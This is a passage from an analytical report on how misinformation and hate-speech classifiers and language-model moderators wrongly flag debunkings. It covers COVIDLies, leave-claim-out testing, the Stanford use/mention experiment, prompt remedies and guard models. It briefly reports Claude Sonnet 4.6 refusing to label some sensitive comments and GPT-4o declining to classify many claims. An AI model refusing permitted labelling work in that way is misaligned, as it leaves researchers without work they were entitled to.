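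This result makes it harder to blame software alone. The users could read the whole post and presumably understood that the writer was describing racism, yet they still wanted it removed. Some may have found the subject unpleasant or thought that the rules prohibited it. The researchers also found that a new way of framing the platform's guidelines was promising, which suggests that people's understanding of the rules is part of the problem. A platform that uses its users' reports as training labels will train its software to repeat their reactions. In a follow-up experiment, witnessing such suppression had a negative effect on Black Americans, so the harm isn't limited to the person who wrote the post.

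Context matters more when the text alone doesn't settle the question, as with a quotation posted without comment. Annotators and models often get no context. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* reviewed 42 datasets of online abuse and found that 20 mentioned intent in their instructions to annotators, but only 15 supplied context such as the surrounding conversation or information about the user. One of the datasets without context was the collection of 24,783 tweets used for van Aken's Twitter results and one of the BERT models. Its instructions mentioned intent, but annotators had to infer it from the text of the tweet alone.

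The detection models used even less context. Of 168 papers on detecting abuse, 16 used information about the user, 10 used information about the post beyond its text, and only two took account of a platform's rules.

The review warns that supplying context can raise privacy concerns, tire annotators and make them disagree more, because they interpret the same background differently. It suggests that platforms could also ask users why they are sharing something. Someone who quotes a speech in dismay could then say so, but an admirer of the speaker could give the same answer.

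## COVID-19 datasets that label the stance a post takes

Most of the classifiers described so far give a post a single label, such as "hateful" or "misinformation". Some researchers instead use software that first finds a known false claim that the post concerns, then labels the post as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. The second step, called *stance detection*, gives debunkings their own label. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers labelled several collections of tweets this way.

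### Two steps instead of one

Suppose a list of false claims includes "The covid vaccine alters your DNA". In the first step, software compares each of the six invented posts given at the start with every claim on the list, much as Meta's matching does. All six match this claim. The match only identifies the claim for the second step and has no consequences yet.

For the second step, researchers often borrow a task called *natural language inference*, in which a program decides whether one text implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Here the first text is the post and the second is the false claim. The assertion implies the claim, and the debunking contradicts it. The nervous question leaves it open, and so does the news report, because what a council candidate tells voters can be false. The joke about pigeons implies the claim if read literally, so a program that misses the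 joke will count it as support. The bare quotation could be read as supporting the claim or not.

A platform that acted only on supporting posts would therefore flag the assertion, probably the joke, and perhaps the quotation. It would also flag "He says vaccines alter DNA, and he is right".

### COVIDLies

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *COVIDLIES*, tested this approach on tweets from March and April 2020. They took 86 misconceptions from a Wikipedia article and reworded each as a plain statement, such as "Coronavirus is caused by 5G". Software picked out the tweets most similar to each misconception, and researchers at a medical school labelled 6,761 pairs of a tweet and a misconception. (An earlier draft had 4,790 pairs.)

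The labels were Agree, Disagree and No Stance, and No Stance covered both neutral and irrelevant tweets. A tweet could disagree with a misconception without mentioning it. For example, if someone tweeted that they expected a long wait for a vaccine, the tweet contradicted the misconception "We're very close to a vaccine".

Four of the researchers labelled the same 200 pairs as a check and agreed on 79% of them. Their Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69.

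For the first step, the best program compared texts using a version of BERT that had already processed 160 million tweets about COVID-19. When a tweet agreed or disagreed with a misconception, the program ranked the right misconception first 61% of the time and in the top ten 96% of the time. For the second step, Hossain and colleagues used inference models trained on general collections of sentence pairs, with no labelled tweets. This is how their best combined system did:

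| Researchers' label | System: Agree | System: Disagree | System: No Stance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 205 | 102 | 363 | 670 |
| Disagree | 24 | 117 | 202 | 343 |
| No Stance | 95 | 593 | 5,060 | 5,748 |

The F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of cases found, were 0.41 for Agree, 0.20 for Disagree and 0.89 for No Stance. Most of the errors behind the low Disagree score wouldn't harm debunkers, because a platform that flagged every tweet the system labelled Agree would flag only 24 of the 343 disagreeing tweets, or 7%. The BERT classifiers in HateCheck flagged about 70% of counterspeech, though that was a different task.

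The system avoided flagging debunkings partly because it flagged very little overall. It missed 69% of the tweets that agreed with a misconception. It was also about four times as likely to flag a disagreeing tweet as one with no stance, so tweets that repeated or discussed a claim still ran some risk of being flagged.

Its Disagree label would be a poor way to find corrections to promote. Of the 812 tweets with this label, 117 disagreed with the misconception and 102 agreed with it.

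### Labels taken from keywords and links

Labelling thousands of tweets by hand is slow, so some researchers have used shortcuts, two of which Jiang, Song and colleagues (2021) describe in *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation*. Lisa Singh and colleagues identified tweets about five myths by searching for particular words and phrases. Karishma Sharma and colleagues counted a tweet as misinformation if it shared content from a source listed as unreliable.

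Both shortcuts can mislabel debunkings. Like Twitter's word rule, a keyword search can't separate a refutation of the 5G rumour from the rumour. Someone who links to an article on a conspiracy website to refute it shares the same link as the site's supporters. As with the mislabelled Wikipedia comments, a classifier trained on these labels will repeat the mistake, and testing it on the same labels won't reveal the problem.

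Links can also make misinformation look reliable. Jiang and colleagues found a tweet that cited a paper on PubMed, a reputable database of medical research, as official proof that 5G could induce coronavirus in skin cells. The paper was later retracted. Choi and Ferrara point out that searching by link also misses people who type out a false claim without linking to a source.

### Questions and comments

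Jiang and colleagues built their own dataset from 90 claims that fact-checkers had found false, using software to find the 20 most relevant tweets for each. Nine volunteers labelled the tweets by hand, three to a tweet. Their agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale.

Annotators chose from eight labels. Of the 1,722 tweets in the final collection, 522 were misinformation, 194 were debunks, 115 were questions about the claim and 99 were comments on it. The other four labels were for tweets that asserted a similar claim, refuted a similar claim, were on the same topic, or were irrelevant.

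These labels suit the six posts better than those in COVIDLies. The nervous question has its own label, and the news report would probably count as a comment. But the boundaries between labels are still unclear. In one tweet that Jiang and colleagues give as an example of a question, the writer asks whether some coronavirus "deaths" are really flu deaths. The writer may want to know, or may be spreading the claim by phrasing it as a question.

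Preparing the claims also blurred the line between use and mention. One fact-checked claim was that a Japanese Nobel laureate had said the virus was artificial and made in China. Software removed the words about the laureate, leaving only the claim about the virus. This made searching easier but discarded the question of whether the person had said it. That question was central to the post about Moderna's chief medical officer, who had never made the "admission" it reported.

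All four models that Jiang and colleagues trained did poorly on comments. None scored above 0.24 on them, and at least one of the better models often labelled them misinformation, probably because a comment on a false claim tends to contain the claim. Scores on questions were much higher, at about 0.7, even though there were almost as few questions to learn from. Questions usually contain a question mark or a phrase like "I wonder", whereas comments have no such marker.

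### Testing on claims the model has not seen

Researchers usually test a classifier by splitting their labelled posts at random into five parts. They train it on four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested it on every part. The random split puts tweets about the same claim in both the training and test sets. One of the 90 claims was that steam from boiling oranges kills the virus. If most of the training tweets about oranges are misinformation, a model can learn to label any tweet that mentions oranges as misinformation and do well on the test tweets about them without detecting anyone's stance.

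In *leave-claim-out testing*, all the tweets about a claim go into the same part of the data split, so the model is never tested on a claim it trained on. This is closer to what a platform faces when a new rumour appears. The table gives F1 scores for a BERT model that reads the claim and the tweet together.

| Training and test | Misinformation | Debunk | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
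| Leave-claim-out | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Leave-claim-out, with extra training data | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The drop from the first row to the second suggests that much of the model's apparent skill came from recognising familiar topics. Results from a second model support this explanation. It was given only the tweet, so it couldn't compare the tweet with the claim, yet it averaged 0.72 across the three classes on the random split, compared with 0.76 for the model given both.

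The last row comes from a follow-up, *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Accurate COVID-19 Information versus Misinformation*, which added training data from COVIDLies, fact-checkers' websites and a large collection of tweets. The F1 score for misinformation rose from 0.51 to 0.70 with fewer than three times as many training examples of misinformation. The score for debunks rose only from 0.47 to 0.56, even though the number of debunks in the training data grew thirtyfold, from 194 to 5,865.

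The new debunks may have been too unlike the refutations that ordinary people write. They were mostly tweets that linked to a fact-check and explanations written by fact-checkers, but ordinary people who refute a rumour on Twitter rarely link to a fact-check. A model trained on professional debunkings may not recognise an informal denial such as "lol no it doesn't".

Some of the new misinformation examples have a different weakness. The researchers took tweets that the older classifier had labelled misinformation and kept those that had since disappeared from Twitter. If the classifier mislabelled a debunking and Twitter removed it by mistake, that debunking entered the training data as misinformation. The researchers tested the new model on the original hand-labelled tweets, so the improvement is real, but this method could still train the next classifier on a platform's mistakes.

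### Language models as stance labellers

Newer systems use large language models to train a stance classifier or to replace it. Choi and Ferrara had GPT-4o write tweets that supported, opposed or were neutral about false claims, and added these to the training data of a smaller model. That model scored 0.78 on supporting tweets, 0.75 on opposing tweets and 0.89 on neutral ones. Its score on opposing tweets is much higher than the 0.20 for Disagree in COVIDLies, although the test sets differ and the newer model had trained on COVID-19 examples. Language models occasionally write a tweet with the opposite stance to the one requested, which then enters the training data with the wrong label.

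In *MythTriage*, Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to directly label the stance of YouTube videos on eight myths about opioid addiction, such as the claim that treating it with medication merely replaces one drug with another. For each myth, six clinical researchers labelled 310 videos as supporting it, opposing it or doing neither, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.76. GPT-4o received a definition of the myth, descriptions of the three labels, five worked examples, and the video's title, description, transcript and tags. It had to give a label, quote a short excerpt and justify its choice.

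GPT-4o's average F1 across the three labels ranged from 0.82 to 0.87, depending on the myth, and from 0.57 to 0.82 without the worked examples. These averages don't show how often it mistook an opposing video for a supporting one, the error that would hurt debunkers.

About 20% of the YouTube search results supported a myth overall and 30% opposed one. If software flagged every video that took a side, about 60% of the flagged videos would be ones that opposed a myth.

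Some videos supported one myth and opposed another. When two of the researchers tried to give each of these videos a single overall stance, their agreement on the first 32 was 0.35 on a scale similar to Fleiss's kappa. After long discussion, it rose to 0.69 on the next 31. They decided to count a video as supporting myths if it debunked a minor myth but promoted a more harmful one. That is reasonable for measuring what viewers see, but a platform would do better to keep the separate labels for each myth, so that a moderator can see which part of the video is the problem.

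Checking every post against every claim can get expensive. The follow-up to Jiang and colleagues' work had more than six million tweets and 12,748 false claims, or over 70 billion possible pairs, so it first discarded most pairs using a search that needs little computation. Jung and colleagues trained a small model on GPT-4o's labels and sent only the harder cases to GPT-4o. They estimated that labelling 164,085 videos for all eight myths would cost about $1,300 with this system and $21,800 with GPT-4o alone. The combined system's scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 and were somewhat lower than those of GPT-4o alone on most myths.

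### When language models miss belief

For *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 900 Reddit comments about three false or mostly false claims and sorted them into belief, fact-check and other. The best language model without task-specific training, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged an F1 of 0.50. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that they trained on the labelled comments, averaged 0.62.

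The language models mainly failed to recognise belief. RoBERTa scored 0.52 on that class, while no language model with reasonably balanced results scored above 0.34. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.17 when the labels were generic, and refused to label some sensitive comments. Lee and colleagues explain that people who correct a claim tend to contradict it openly or cite evidence, whereas people who believe it often joke or get angry on the assumption that it is true. A platform that used these models would let a lot of misinformation through, but this mistake at least wouldn't lead it to punish debunkers.

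However, the comparison favoured RoBERTa. The data covered only three claims and was split five ways, so RoBERTa was trained on comments about the same claims it was tested on. It could therefore learn the topics, which leave-claim-out testing is meant to prevent, while the language models had no such advantage. Stronger language models have also come out since. The wording of the labels also affected the results. On the claim that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California, replacing generic labels with ones written for that claim raised one score from 0.31 to 0.54.

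Another of the three claims was that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach to cure COVID-19, which the fact-checker PolitiFact rated mostly false. A comment such as "Please don't drink bleach just because Trump told you to" would oppose bleach as a cure but support the claim about Trump. A program can label it correctly only if the first step has picked the right claim.

### What the claim list and the text leave out

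Two-step systems need a list of false claims, so they can't label a post's stance towards a rumour that nobody has added yet. Leave-claim-out testing doesn't measure this problem, because the model in the table was given the text of each test claim alongside the tweet, though it had never trained on those claims. Its scores therefore apply to the period after a fact-checker has addressed a rumour, when much of the spreading may already be over.

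Entries on the list can also go out of date. The claim that Trump had caught COVID-19 was false in March 2020 but true in October. The follow-up study therefore considered only tweets posted between ten weeks before a fact-check and two weeks after it. This avoids mislabelling later tweets that report the truth, but it misses old rumours that come back.

A post's stance may depend on the conversation around it. "Utter rubbish" opposes whatever it replies to, and "Exactly. Wake up, people." supports it, but neither names a claim for the first step to find. RumourEval, a 2017 project by Derczynski and colleagues, dealt with this by using whole Twitter threads and labelling each reply as supporting, denying, querying or commenting on a rumour.

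Tone is hard for people to judge, as well as for software. Hossain and colleagues had to resolve a disagreement about a tweet that praised everyone for stocking up on water to survive the coronavirus and added that Diet Coke and cheeseburgers obviously wouldn't kill them first. One researcher thought the tweet agreed that drinking water protects against the virus, and another thought it took no stance. They settled on No Stance, partly because the tweet was sarcastic.

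They also told annotators to ignore images and links, because the models they were testing couldn't use them. This made the comparison fair, but some labels may be wrong for the post as a whole. If someone repeats a false claim in the text and attaches a screenshot with "FAKE" stamped across it, an annotator who follows the instructions has to label the tweet Agree, and a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Jung and colleagues' system had a similar limitation, because it used transcripts but not the videos themselves.

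## The 2024 Stanford experiment on use and mention

Researchers used the COVID-19 datasets to test whether software could recognise a post's stance towards a false claim. In 2024, Gligorić and four colleagues at Stanford University asked whether language models could tell use from mention, and whether they were more likely to flag a debunking when they couldn't. The team presented the results that June at a computational linguistics conference in Mexico City.

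The researchers gave a language model a written definition of misinformation and asked whether a post met it. OpenAI has since replaced the models they tested, so the error rates are out of date. But Chance and Chang (2026) report in *Policy Over Purpose* that platforms are turning to systems that use the same method.

### Tweets and replies about four vaccine myths

The posts about misinformation came from an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2023), whose researchers collected examples to train a program to write polite corrections. They started with about 14 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, posted between December 2020 and July 2021, and used a classifier to find misinformation. A keyword search narrowed the results to four subjects: Bill Gates, microchips, infertility and changes to DNA. The researchers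 then read the remaining tweets to remove the classifier's mistakes, which left 798 tweets with 11,970 replies.

Most of the replies didn't dispute anything. A second classifier picked out 2,852 that seemed to, and the researchers read these and kept 754, which answered 238 different tweets. Few were ideal corrections, because 288 were rude, 573 gave no evidence, and 166 didn't explicitly reject either the claim or the person making it.

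A program trained on these replies alone would have learned to write rude ones, so He and colleagues recruited 17 students to write better replies. They gave each student up to 50 tweets and written advice on effective corrections, and kept 591 of the students' replies.

The two kinds of reply are very different. When somebody tweeted that the vaccine was really gene therapy, a Twitter user replied, "You are born to speak nothing but lies," which opposes the tweet without mentioning its claim. A student answered the same tweet by saying it was incorrect, explaining what the mRNA does, and asking the writer not to repeat the misinformation.

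Gligorić and colleagues counted the original tweets as uses and the replies as mentions. They did the same with two collections of hateful statements and expert replies. As a check, two annotators labelled a random 160 texts and found that every original post used the problematic language and every reply mentioned it. But only about 40 of the 160 were replies to misinformation. If one such reply in 20 had been mislabelled, a sample of 40 would still have had about a one in eight chance of including none of the errors.

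### Two questions about each text

The models received each text without the tweet it answered. In one task, they had to classify the text as using or mentioning misinformation. The prompt gave using misinformation "to deliberately deceive" as an example of use, and paraphrasing it to express a lack of support as an example of mention.

In the other task, the models had to label the text as misinformation or not. The prompt defined misinformation as text that is inaccurate, or that contains some truth but ignores facts that would change the impression it gives. It did not refer to use and mention. A good debunking is accurate, so a model that applied the definition correctly would not label it as misinformation.

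The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and an older version of GPT-3.5 on both tasks. They also tried a RoBERTa classifier that other researchers had trained to detect fake news, but only on the misinformation task. These are the error rates:

| Model | Debunkings taken for uses | False posts taken for mentions | Debunkings called misinformation | False posts called acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
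| GPT-4 | 23.44% | 3.89% | 10.21% | 8.02% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.05% | 49.76% | 22.11% | 13.85% |
| GPT-3.5, older version | 34.38% | 40.08% | 26.12% | 19.44% |
| RoBERTa fake news | – | – | 97.93% | 5.10% |

GPT-4 was the best model overall on both tasks, yet it misclassified nearly a quarter of the debunkings as uses and labelled a tenth of them misinformation. GPT-3.5-turbo had an error rate of only 8.05% on mentions, but it also classified half of the false posts as mentions, so it apparently favoured that answer regardless of the text.

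RoBERTa flagged 97.93% of the debunkings, but it also flagged 94.9% of the false posts, so the first figure does not show a particular bias against debunkings. Its average error rate was slightly worse than random guessing. The tweets may have differed so much from its training texts that it classified nearly all of them as fake.

On hate speech, GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies for uses and classified 8.89% of the replies as hateful. The rates varied with the group discussed. GPT-4 flagged 12.15% of the replies that opposed hatred of Jewish people, 0.76% of those that defended migrants, and none of those that defended disabled people.

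One possible reason is that GPT-3.5-turbo was more likely to flag anything about Jewish people than anything about migrants, whichever side the writer took. It flagged 14.15% of the replies about Jewish people and caught 98% of the hateful posts about them. For migrants, it flagged 0.39% of the replies and caught only 54% of the hateful posts. The commercial services in the later audit reacted to the names of groups in much the same way.

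### Quotation marks and angry words

In this experiment, the models made more errors on debunkings that contained quotation marks. GPT-4 misclassified 25% of these debunkings as misinformation, compared with 9.84% of those without quotation marks. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures were 45% and 21.79%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original is especially extreme, to distance themselves from it. The models may have reacted to the extreme wording and given the quotation marks too little weight.

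These percentages are based on very few posts. They and the published test statistics are consistent with only about 20 debunkings that contained quotation marks, of which GPT-4 flagged five. If it had flagged four, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The hate speech figures show a difference in the same direction but are consistent with just seven replies that contained quotation marks, of which GPT-4 flagged two.

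The small number also suggests how often people leave the marks off online, since He and colleagues had collected 1,345 replies.

The researchers also looked for words that set the wrongly flagged debunkings apart from the others. They used a statistical method that compares how often each word appears in two groups of texts and accounts for how much rare words vary by chance. For GPT-4, the method produced two lists, one beginning with "please", "vaccine", "therapy", "gene" and "misinformation", and the other with "fake", "news", "lying" and "lies".

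According to Gligorić and colleagues, the "vaccine" list comes from the debunkings that GPT-4 wrongly flagged. They conclude that models treat certain vaccine terms as forbidden even when somebody only mentions them, perhaps because OpenAI trained its models not to produce health disinformation. On this reading, debunkers who used blunt words such as "fake" and "lying" were less likely to be wrongly flagged because their disagreement was obvious.

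However, the definitions printed with the lists in the April 2024 preprint imply the opposite. By those definitions, the "fake" and "lying" list comes from the debunkings that GPT-4 called misinformation, and the "vaccine" list from the ones it passed. Either the definitions or the interpretation must be wrong. Which one is wrong affects what advice debunkers could be given, like the advice in Meta's guidelines at the time on how publishers could word counterspeech so that it wouldn't be mistaken for hate speech. If the interpretation is right, debunkers should be blunt, but if the definitions are right, they should be polite and explain the science.

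The definitions seem more plausible. The "vaccine" list also contains "stop", "wrong", "correct" and "uses", and reads like the students' replies, which politely reject the claim and explain how mRNA works. It is hard to see why GPT-4 would flag those. The other list reads like angry replies from real users, and GPT-3.5-turbo's version includes "media", "journalism" and "crazy". Someone who saw only a short text about lying media might well think its writer was a conspiracy theorist.

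This is still a guess. The abstract of the published version contains no claim about particular words, and the safest conclusion is that the debunkings that were flagged differed in vocabulary from those that passed. That difference may have as much to do with who wrote them as with vaccines.

If the definitions are right, the experiment probably understates how often GPT-4 would have wrongly flagged real users. GPT-4's overall error rate of 10.21% would mean about 137 mistakes in the full collection of 1,345 replies. If all of them were in the 754 replies from Twitter, the error rate for those would be 18%. The true rate would be lower, since GPT-4 presumably flagged some of the students' replies too.

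### Whether one mistake causes the other

Gligorić and colleagues argue that models flag debunkings because they confuse use and mention. To test this, they checked whether each model wrongly flagged more of the debunkings and replies to hate speech it had mistaken for uses than of those it had correctly recognised as mentions. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.78% of the texts it had mistaken for uses and 4.54% of the others. The other two models showed the same pattern, and differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. On hate speech alone, though, GPT-4's difference was small enough to be due to chance.

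The two mistakes tend to occur on the same texts, but this comparison can't show that one causes the other. The researchers asked the two questions separately, so a model's answer about use and mention had no direct effect on its answer about misinformation. Some texts may be hard to classify on either question, and a model that guesses at both answers will sometimes get both wrong. For example, without the tweet it replies to, "You are born to speak nothing but lies" contains no claim that a model could recognise as used or mentioned, and very little to help it answer the question about misinformation.

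Other results fit the causal explanation poorly. GPT-4 correctly judged that about 84% of the texts it had supposedly mistaken for uses were not misinformation, so it often reached the right verdict without distinguishing use from mention. GPT-3.5-turbo mistook far fewer debunkings for uses than GPT-4 did, yet it labeled twice as many debunkings as misinformation.

The published figures also disagree with each other. For misinformation alone, GPT-4 flagged 16.03% of the debunkings it had confused and 4.2% of the rest. If it had confused 23.44% of them, as the results for the first task state, it would have flagged about 7% overall:

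0.2344 × 16.03% + 0.7656 × 4.2% ≈ 7.0%

But its overall rate was 10.21%, which is possible only if about half of the debunkings were in the confused group. The same calculation for GPT-3.5-turbo also gives about half, although it had supposedly confused only 8.05%. The models' settings allowed some randomness, so a second run would have given slightly different answers, but not different enough to turn 8% into half. Perhaps the researchers sorted the debunkings differently for this comparison. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the gap between 15.78% and 4.54% is weak evidence that the two mistakes even go together.

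### Teaching a model the distinction

A better way to test for cause is to change how a model handles mentions and see whether it flags fewer debunkings. Gligorić and colleagues did this by rewriting the prompt. Their full remedy had four parts:

- a definition of use and mention
- an instruction that a text which mentions misinformation in order to debunk it is not misinformation
- several examples with the correct answers
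- a request to reason step by step before answering

The examples showed the reasoning in worked answers. In the hate speech version, one text called gay people a burden to society, and the worked answer was that it used hateful language and was therefore hateful. Another text said it was "incredibly ignorant" to claim this. Its worked answer was that the writer mentioned hateful language to oppose it, so the text was not hateful.

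The researchers also tried the examples alone and the instruction alone. These are GPT-4's results on misinformation. The average error is the mean of the false positive rate on debunkings and the false negative rate on false posts.

| Prompt | Debunkings wrongly flagged | False posts caught | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.21% | 91.98% | 9.1% |
| Examples only | 5.28% | 86.09% | 9.6% |
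| Instruction only | 7.33% | 89.57% | 8.9% |
| Full remedy | 4.18% | 89.57% | 7.3% |

The examples alone halved the number of wrongly flagged debunkings, but GPT-4 also missed many more false posts, and its average error rose slightly. The examples seem to have made it more lenient towards everything. With the full remedy, its average error fell, so it did get better at separating debunkings from misinformation. The improvement was larger on hate speech. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.55% of replies, down from 8.89%, and caught 77.61% of hateful posts, down from 80%.

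### What the remedy does to 1,000 posts

Suppose a platform receives 500 debunkings and 500 false posts about vaccines. With the original prompt, GPT-4 would flag about 51 of the debunkings and 460 of the false posts. With the full remedy, it would flag about 21 debunkings and 448 false posts. It would therefore wrongly flag about 30 fewer debunkings but miss about 12 more false posts. Precision would rise from about 90% to 96%.

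Whether the remedy is a good trade depends on the mix of posts. It saves about 6 in every 100 debunkings and misses about 2.4 more in every 100 false posts. Once false posts outnumber debunkings by more than about 2.5 to one, the additional false posts it misses outnumber the debunkings it saves. Choi and Ferrara found a ratio of nearly three to one on Twitter. With 750 false posts and 250 debunkings, the remedy would save about 15 debunkings and miss about 18 more false posts. A platform might still prefer that, for example if it removes what it flags and considers removing a debunking worse than missing a false post.

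The same remedy worked much less well with GPT-3.5-turbo. It cut the false positive rate on debunkings by 73%, but the model also caught 27% fewer false posts. Given the model's original error rates and 500 posts of each kind, it would correctly leave up about 81 more debunkings but miss about 117 more false posts. The examples alone would have worked better for this model, with about 64 more debunkings left up and about 33 more false posts missed. Gligorić and colleagues describe the pattern as similar to GPT-4's, which is true of the false positives but not of the missed misinformation. A prompt that helps one model can make another's results considerably worse, so an operator who changes models would need to test the prompt again.

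### Which part of the remedy helped

The remedy is better evidence of cause than the earlier comparison, because the researchers changed the prompt and kept the debunkings the same. But they changed several things in the prompt at once, including adding an explicit statement that a debunking isn't misinformation. GPT-4 may have flagged fewer debunkings because this statement indicated the answer the researchers wanted, without getting any better at telling use from mention.

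The researchers could have checked this with a prompt that said only "Do not flag texts that oppose a false claim". If that had worked just as well, teaching the model about use and mention would have been unnecessary. They also didn't test step-by-step reasoning by itself. The original prompt made the models answer at once, so some of the improvement may have come from letting GPT-4 reason before answering.

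Which explanation is right may not matter much to a platform. Gligorić and colleagues argue that moderation systems already make implicit judgements about when people may repeat harmful language, and that the systems' operators should state those judgements. Adding the instruction does that, even if the model learns nothing about language from it.

But definitions in a prompt don't always help. Chance and Chang tested language models on reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Reclaimed slurs are probably a harder problem, because the right answer can depend on who is speaking, whereas a well-written debunking is usually recognisable from its text.

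Anyone who wants to copy the misinformation version of the remedy will have to reconstruct it, because the preprint includes only the hate speech version. The hate speech prompt also contains what must be a misprint. It already states that the text mentions hateful language and is not hateful, right after the space for the new text, where the model should start reasoning. If the researchers had used this prompt, GPT-4 would presumably have called almost everything acceptable, but it caught 77.61% of the hateful posts.

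### Every mention in the test is also an objection

All the mentions in the experiment come from people who were opposing a false or hateful statement. The experiment therefore covers only two of the six invented posts about DNA at the start, the assertion and the debunking. It includes no deliberate sample of news reports, sincere questions, jokes or quotations without comment. A model could do well by recognising disagreement, or even just a certain tone, without being able to recognise when someone repeats a claim neutrally.

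The prompts have the same limitation. Both of their examples of mentioning misinformation involve opposing it, so a model that followed them closely might have no clear basis for classifying the headline "Council candidate tells voters the covid vaccine alters your DNA". The full remedy might help, because it includes an instruction to consider whether the writer is using the claim or mentioning it. But that instruction protects mentions only "when debunking", and a neutral headline doesn't debunk the claim.

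The experiment also doesn't include mentions that endorse a claim, such as "He says vaccines alter DNA, and he is right". In the worked examples, "mentioned" always leads to "not hateful", so a model might learn to pass this kind of post too. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy could also let harmful material spread if people disguise it as counterspeech. They recommend further testing before any platform adopts the remedy.

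Some of the labels are also doubtful. The tweet about South Africa's chief justice is labelled a use, although its writer seems to deplore the claim. The keyword search would have found the tweet because it contains "DNA", and human checkers then kept it. If GPT-4 recognised the writer's disapproval and passed the tweet, the experiment recorded that as a mistake.

One tweet can't show how common this problem is, but the 754 Twitter replies answered only 238 tweets, so a single mislabelled tweet could appear in several pairs. Mislabelling could also make the remedy seem to let through more false posts than it does, because some of the 12 extra ones in the example above might be criticisms that GPT-4 had learned to recognise.

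A different problem is that the reply paired with that tweet may itself contain a false statement. It calls the claim about DNA wrong and adds, without evidence, that somebody had misquoted the judge. If the judge did say it, the reply debunks one false claim while making another. Because the prompt defined misinformation as inaccurate text, a model could have a sound reason to flag the reply and still have it counted as a false positive. The same applies to the user who wrote that somebody was born to speak nothing but lies, which is presumably an exaggeration.

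The four vaccine myths were also well known by 2024, so the models' training data probably included many articles refuting them. The experiment doesn't show how the models would treat a debunking of a new rumour, when their training data might not establish which side was right.

Gligorić and colleagues did not ask people to sort the texts under the same conditions, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. They cite research in which people struggled to tell someone mentioning a fact from someone stating an opinion. If readers who saw only the replies had also misjudged one in ten, that would suggest GPT-4's errors came more from missing context than from the model itself.

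He and colleagues had run into this problem in their own project, which needed a classifier to recognise replies that refuted a tweet. They gave it both the tweet and the reply because they expected that to help it classify the relationship more accurately. A platform can do the same, since it knows which post a reply is answering.

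## Language models that moderate from a written policy

Gligorić and colleagues got GPT-4 to flag fewer debunkings by adding instructions and examples to its prompt. A platform that moderates with a language model can put its whole policy in the prompt, so exempting debunkers may take only one more sentence, but the model may not apply that sentence to the right posts. Recent tests suggest that the wording of a rule can greatly change how many acceptable posts a model flags, but those tests mostly used hateful or dangerous content, and misinformation may be harder to judge.

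### From a written rule to a verdict

To exempt debunkings of the claim about vaccines and DNA, an operator might put this rule in the policy prompt:

> Flag a post if its author presents as true the claim that a covid vaccine alters human DNA. Do not flag a post that denies the claim, reports that somebody else made it, or asks whether it is true. Do flag a report whose wording endorses the claim, such as "Doctor admits vaccine alters DNA".

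The last sentence is there to catch posts like the one about Moderna's chief medical officer.

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. If the prompt ends by asking whether the post breaks the rule, the operator can therefore compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Google's ShieldGemma works this way, as Chance and Chang describe. Its score is

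P(violation) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "No" has 0.36, the score is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the post. Other models write out a verdict, sometimes with reasons.

An operator can add this exemption to a policy prompt by editing the text. To teach it to an ordinary classifier, the operator would have to collect and label suitable posts and retrain the classifier. The rule above also names the false claim, so the model doesn't have to determine whether the claim is false. Determining this used to be a serious obstacle. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on fact-checked claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Newer models probably contain more knowledge, but their training can't establish whether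 a rumour that started this morning is true. However, somebody has to keep the list of named claims up to date.

ShieldGemma is also a guard model, meaning Google trained it specifically to label content as safe or unsafe. Guard models differ in how much of their policy an operator can see and change. ShieldGemma takes the policy text as part of its input. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns "safe" or "unsafe" and names one or more of the 14 hazard categories Meta trained it on. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, reports whether a request is harmful without naming the rule it breaks. Its policy is contained in its training data, so an operator can't exempt debunking by editing a written rule.

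Developers have built guard models mainly to check users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, but platforms and researchers also use them on social media posts, which are a different kind of text.

### Judging the same comment by three rules

If a model really follows the policy in its prompt, its verdict on a post should change when a change in the policy calls for it. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this with three rules:

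- The wording rule flags posts in which offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant.
- The intent rule flags posts whose author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
- The guidance rule flags posts that give practical instructions for harmful behaviour.

A post that quotes a threat in order to condemn it might break the wording rule but not the intent rule. The researchers gave each rule separately to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. The posts came from four existing datasets.

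Those datasets had no separate labels for wording, intent and guidance, so the researchers produced them with a method they call DECO. They had another model, GPT-4.1, score each post from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the rules, and then used formulas to turn the scores into labels. The formula for intent uses three of the features. H is how far the post concerns harmful themes, S is how strongly its author supports the thing described, and D is how far the author criticises it, questions it or reports it neutrally. A post counts as harmful if

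H > 3, S > 3 and S − D > 2

Here are two invented posts with invented scores:

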